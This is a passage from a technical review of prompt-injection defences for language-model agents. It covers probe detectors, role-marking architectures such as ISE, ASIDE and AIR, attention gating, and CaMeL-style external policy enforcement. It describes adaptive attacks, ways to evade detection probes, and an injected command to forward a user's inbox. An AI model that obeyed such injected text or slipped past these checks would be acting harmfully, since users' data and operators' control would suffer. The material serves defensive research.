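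A detector also has to withstand attackers who know about it. Dong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections until they compromised the agent, and their probe still reached AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But this search rewarded only success against the agent, and they acknowledge that neither of their adaptive attacks directly optimised against the probe. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, the attacker had no access to detector scores either. An attacker with the weights of an open model could train a similar probe and keep only the injections that compromised the model and escaped detection.

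A detector based on role scores might be harder to evade. Ye and colleagues found that injected commands succeeded more often when their Userness was higher, so an attacker who lowered the score might also weaken the attack. A detector that relies on obvious attack wording lacks this advantage, because an attacker can remove the wording without making the command less effective. The advantage holds only if the role representation helps cause compliance and the probe measures the part that does.

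A company that uses a closed model through an API can't read any of these signals. Even on open models, Attention Tracker can't use the faster methods of computing attention, because they don't return the full weights it needs.

Dong and colleagues gave transcripts from other agents to Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen's exposure probe, which detected injections about as well as each agent's own probe. A company could therefore monitor a closed model for injections by running a small open model beside it. But the second model has no access to how the agent represented the injected text, so it can't show whether the agent mistook that text for its user's.

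The exposure signal also appeared in the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, before any chat training, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. That test marked the roles with plain words instead of special tokens. The probe therefore works on models that haven't learned to use role tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the tags work.

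## Building the separation in, or enforcing it outside the model

Detectors leave the model unchanged, but other defences modify it so that every token of a web page carries a mark of its source. The provider's software can supply this mark because it assembles the input from the operator's text, the user's text and tool outputs. The mark enters the network in a form that an attacker can't type.

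Once the mark is in the input, a probe can easily find it. It is less clear whether the model relies on the mark when the style of the text contradicts it, such as when a command in a web page reads like a user's request.

### A vector for each role

Role tags appear only at the edges of a passage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that with so few tokens carrying the signal, it is likely to fade in long inputs. Their method, ISE, marks every token instead. It learns one vector for each of four roles (system, user, data and output) and adds it to the token's lookup vector:

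input vector = e(token) + s(role).

Suppose the word "answer" has the lookup vector (3, 1), the user role has the vector (1, 0) and the data role has (0, 2). The word then enters the network as (4, 1) in a user's request and as (3, 3) in a web page. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the four role vectors add only 16,384 parameters.

Wu and colleagues trained the role vectors together with the rest of the network and compared the result with models trained the same way but without role vectors. The average share of attacks resisted rose by up to 15.75% on a benchmark of injections in data, and by up to 18.68% on a broader benchmark that also covers harmful requests and attempts to extract the system prompt.

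### Rotating the data

ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues leave the instruction tokens alone and rotate the lookup vectors of data tokens. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

In two dimensions, "answer" at (3, 1) rotates to (−1, 3) when it appears in data. Its length stays the same, and the dot product of the two versions is 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0, so they are perpendicular. A second word at (2, 1) rotates to (−1, 2). The dot product of the two words is 7 both before and after the rotation, so words in data keep their relations to one another. This lets the model reuse what it learned about language before the change.

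The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to work with it. With thousands of dimensions, a rotated word's vector is very unlikely to exactly match another word's ordinary vector, though it could in two dimensions. If it did, the model couldn't tell the two words apart from the vector alone. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3 8B and got the best separation score at 90.

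### Following the mark through the layers

Zverev and colleagues then trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the pretrained model, and the other three had the same fine-tuning but different architectures: ordinary, ISE and ASIDE. Even the fine-tuned model with the ordinary architecture had special tokens and a written explanation to mark which text was data.

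They built the probing set from Alpaca, a public collection of tasks in which many instructions come with data to work on. In half of the examples, they replaced the data with a random instruction from another task. They recorded the hidden state of every token in a balanced subset of 517 prompts and fitted a logistic regression at each layer, holding out 30% of the data for testing.

The pretrained and ordinary versions needed several layers before a probe could reliably separate the two kinds of token. Probe accuracy for ISE started at 100% but fell in later layers to about the level of the ordinary version. ASIDE also started at 100% and kept the highest accuracy throughout.

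Both methods write the role directly into the input, so the perfect scores at the start are expected. In later layers, ISE's mark adds little to what a linear probe can already read in an ordinary model, while the effect of ASIDE's rotation persists. Zverev and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the last token's hidden state with that of the ordinary version. For ISE, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at layer 9. For ASIDE, it started near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and then fell to about 0.7, so the model hadn't simply learned to reverse the rotation in its early layers.

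In the probing set, wording is a weak but usable cue to whether a token belongs to the instruction or the data. If the replacement passages were about as long as the originals, a probe that labelled all instruction-like text as instructions would be right on all the instruction tokens and half of the data tokens, or 75% overall. In the later layers, the probe could also use the special tokens and the order of the passages, since the instruction comes before the data.

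### Better separation with incomplete protection

To test whether the models act on the mark, Zverev and colleagues used the separation score described earlier, which measures how often a model ignores a question placed in the data that it would answer if it appeared in the instructions. They measured usefulness as the share of the models' answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older GPT-3.5 model.

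| Model | Separation: ordinary | ISE | ASIDE | Usefulness: ordinary | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 76.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

ASIDE raised separation in all of these models with little loss of usefulness. ISE improved usefulness but not separation. On Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE scored 83.1% for separation and ISE 65.9%. The largest gain, 44.1 points for Mistral 7B, is less impressive than it looks because that model also answered the stray questions much less often when they were among its instructions (25.3% of the time, down from 45.0%).

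The average attack success rate over six models also fell. It dropped from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of commands hidden in emails, web pages and tables, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on StruQ's benchmark, where the injected command is to output a fixed word.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B differs from the average. ASIDE lowered attack success on StruQ's benchmark only from 43.3% to 41.3%, which is within the variation between runs. In the simplest attack, which places the command after the data without disguising it, success rose from 21.6% to 36.1%. Yet this is the model in which ASIDE let probes separate instruction and data tokens most clearly. A model therefore doesn't necessarily act on a token's role, even when a linear probe can read that role in every layer.

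Zverev and colleagues tested the effect of the rotation on 1,000 prompts with a stray instruction in the data. When they gave that instruction's tokens their unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model carried out the instruction almost twice as often. The words were identical in both conditions, so the rotation caused the difference. But the model still followed some rotated instructions, so the rotation only partly outweighed the other cues. It would also be useful to test the reverse by rotating a genuine instruction. If the model still followed it, the instruction's wording or position would be determining the outcome.

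Zverev and colleagues also looked for a direction at layer 15 that is active on instructions. It was active on 39% of the tokens in injected instructions in the ordinary model and 15% in the ASIDE model. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the examples without instructions had rotated vectors in the ASIDE model, so the direction could partly reflect the rotation. That makes the remaining 15% more informative, since the direction was active on those tokens even though their vectors had been rotated to mark them as data.

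The training data may explain why the mark is only partly effective. Zverev and colleagues used ordinary tasks with no attacks, to isolate the effect of the architecture. In such data, text in the instruction slot nearly always reads like an instruction, so the mark and the style match. Training therefore doesn't penalise a model for relying on style instead of the mark.

### A signal at every layer

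Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, start from the suspicion that a mark added only at the input loses force on its way through the network. Their method, AIR, adds it again in every layer:

h′ = h + s_ℓ(role).

Each layer learns its own vectors, so the signal can fit the form of the hidden states at that depth. For Llama-3.1-8B with three levels of privilege, this adds 33 × 3 × 4,096 parameters, or about 0.4 million, which is 0.005% of the model.

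Kariyappa and Suh also trained their models on conflicts between mark and style, using two methods from earlier defences. StruQ, called supervised training below, marks instructions and data with special tokens, adds injected instructions to some of the data, and trains the model to reproduce the answer to the original task. SecAlign, called preference training below, gives the model two answers to a prompt with an injection, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the first.

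With either kind of training, special tokens, ISE and AIR all held ready-made attacks to a success rate of 1% or less. Kariyappa and Suh then used an automated search with access to the model's weights, which looks for a string of tokens that makes the model print a fixed phrase. This separated the methods:

| Model and training | Special tokens | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
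| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that its advantage over the next best method was 1.6 to 9.2 times, but in the last row it was only 1.4 times. They also see steady improvement as marks go from the edges of a passage to every token, and then to every layer. The results for the two larger models fit that account, but on Llama-3.2-3B, ISE did worse than special tokens.

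These results are behavioural. A linear probe would add little, since it could detect AIR's vector at any layer right after the network adds it. The attack rates are better evidence of whether the model uses the signal, because the injected text is an instruction in the data role. But all the attacks were meant to make the model output the same phrase, and the tests had only one turn and no tools. Kariyappa and Suh note that the method offers no formal guarantee.

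### When training teaches position instead of role

Training on marked examples can succeed because the model memorizes attacks, as described earlier, rather than learning to separate roles. The usual training sets encourage this because injected instructions appear only in the low-ranking role.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence lifting that restriction, either to the user message, where it had no authority, or to the system message, where it did. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. The trained model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Training had made the model less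 sensitive to role, because it learned to resist the sentence in either message.

To rule out this kind of memorization, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless but ambiguous prompts and used attacks only in the tests. For example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis, and the user message asks what would happen if people lived forever. The right response classifies the question instead of answering it.

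The model got better at resisting these attacks, but its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, regardless of which message they appeared in. After the researchers added training examples with the contents swapped, resistance to attempts to extract a secret rose from 33% to 96%.

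The retrained model had a different weakness. When the system message contained an instruction to check a password, the model was right every time, but accuracy fell below 50% when a few general sentences, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, came before the instruction. Similar sentences placed after the instruction did much less harm. Wang and colleagues got the same decline by inserting blank tokens, or by changing only the position numbers that the network assigns to the tokens. The model was giving special weight to text near the start and treating the rest of the system message as no more important than the user's message. This resembles the effect of position on Systemness in gpt-oss-20b.

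Their remedy uses the position numbers as a role signal. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. With d = 512, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521. The tokens within each message stay in the same order. An attacker can't change the gap because the software assigns the numbers. In Llama models, attention in every layer depends on the distance between tokens, so this signal, like AIR's, recurs throughout the network.

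On the original training set, the gap raised resistance to extraction attempts from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma. Attempts to take over the model's task still often succeeded, with resistance rising only from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma. One Llama score fell from 90% to 85%. Specially trained tag tokens made almost no difference in Llama. On the training set with exchanged contents, the gap also reduced dependence on position and had little effect on ordinary answers.

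The gap marks the role of the text because these prompts have only one boundary, between a system message and a user message. A long agent session switches repeatedly between the user, the model and its tools. A single jump in position couldn't label all of those passages, and the experiments don't cover such sessions.

### Gating attention

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presented a successor that leaves the token vectors unchanged and limits how much each attention head attends to untrusted text. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. A learned gate between 0 and 1 then multiplies the head's weight on each kind of token, and the head rescales its weights to sum to 1. If a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected command, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to 91% and 9%. Other heads can keep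 their gates open, so the model can still use the untrusted text.

Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates, which have 46,080 parameters in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared their method with ASIDE on gpt-oss-20b, and with a newer version of SecAlign on both gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison isn't fully independent, because they were promoting their own method and three of them had worked on ASIDE.

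SecAlign's results depend heavily on the attacker. On gpt-oss-20b, the ready-made injections in one benchmark never succeeded, with or without a defence. The researchers then trained a second language model, by trial and error, to rewrite the injections for a particular target. The best attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that score well on fixed benchmarks.

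The 10% success rate may make the gates look more effective than they are. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates reached only 3%, and Shilov and colleagues think it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. An attack with access to the model's weights reached a 50% success rate against the gated model too, although it needed about three times as much computation.

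The older defences also damaged abilities unrelated to injection. On a test of professional knowledge with five worked examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b scored 68.3% without a defence, 59.4% with SecAlign, 52.1% with ASIDE and 67.2% with the gates. On school mathematics with one worked example, SecAlign reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 93.7% to 2.0%. ASIDE completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo because it mostly failed to produce usable tool calls. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the cause was the narrow training data, which consisted of single-turn tasks. If they are right, the problem may be how ASIDE models learn to use the rotation rather than the rotation itself.

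### Role probes on defended models

Shilov and colleagues ran role-confusion probes on their gated model, as well as experiments that disabled individual heads. Zverev and colleagues trained their probes on real instructions and data, so these aren't role probes. Kariyappa and Suh judged their methods by the models' behaviour, and so did Wang and colleagues.

In a gated model, high Userness for an injected command doesn't necessarily mean that the defence has failed. The model could represent the command as user text and still ignore it, because the heads that would carry the command to the answer read little from it. For ISE, AIR and ASIDE, role scores are more likely to make a failed defence look successful. A role probe trained on their marks could give the correct role at every layer while the model still followed the style.

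A better test would vary the mark and the style independently, as in the experiment proposed earlier for role tags, and record compliance as well as role scores. The swap by Zverev and colleagues covers half of this design, since it changed the mark but kept the wording fixed.

### Permissions outside the model

All of these defences rely on the model to respond correctly to a signal. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that role labels and delimiters are useful but don't create a hard security boundary, and lists external policy engines among the alternatives. In such a design, ordinary software decides which content may authorise an action. The impossibility argument by Pant and colleagues does not apply to designs of this kind.

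*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a well-known system that enforces the separation outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the venue in Anna's latest email and add it to the calendar. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the venue and creates the event. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and returns the venue. A conventional interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

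If the email also contains a command to forward the whole inbox, the second model may well mistake it for the user's instruction. The inbox still can't be forwarded, because the program has no such step and the model that read the email can't add one. An attacker can still corrupt the value, for example by giving a false venue. When such a value would affect something sensitive, a policy could use the record of sources to limit the harm. For example, it could stop the program from sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted email, or require the user's approval first.

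FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) applies the same principle of information-flow control by labeling data and checking the labels before the agent acts. Zverev and colleagues regard both systems as complementary to ASIDE, because they use code outside the model to restrict what the agent can do, while ASIDE's architecture may reduce how often the model misreads its input.

The restriction interferes with some legitimate tasks that depend on instructions in untrusted text. In AgentDojo's landlord task, a planner that hasn't read the notice can't plan the steps it calls for. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the policies, and the guarantees cover only the actions those policies restrict. The interpreter would not block an injected sentence that makes a summary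 misleading, because it involves no forbidden tool call.
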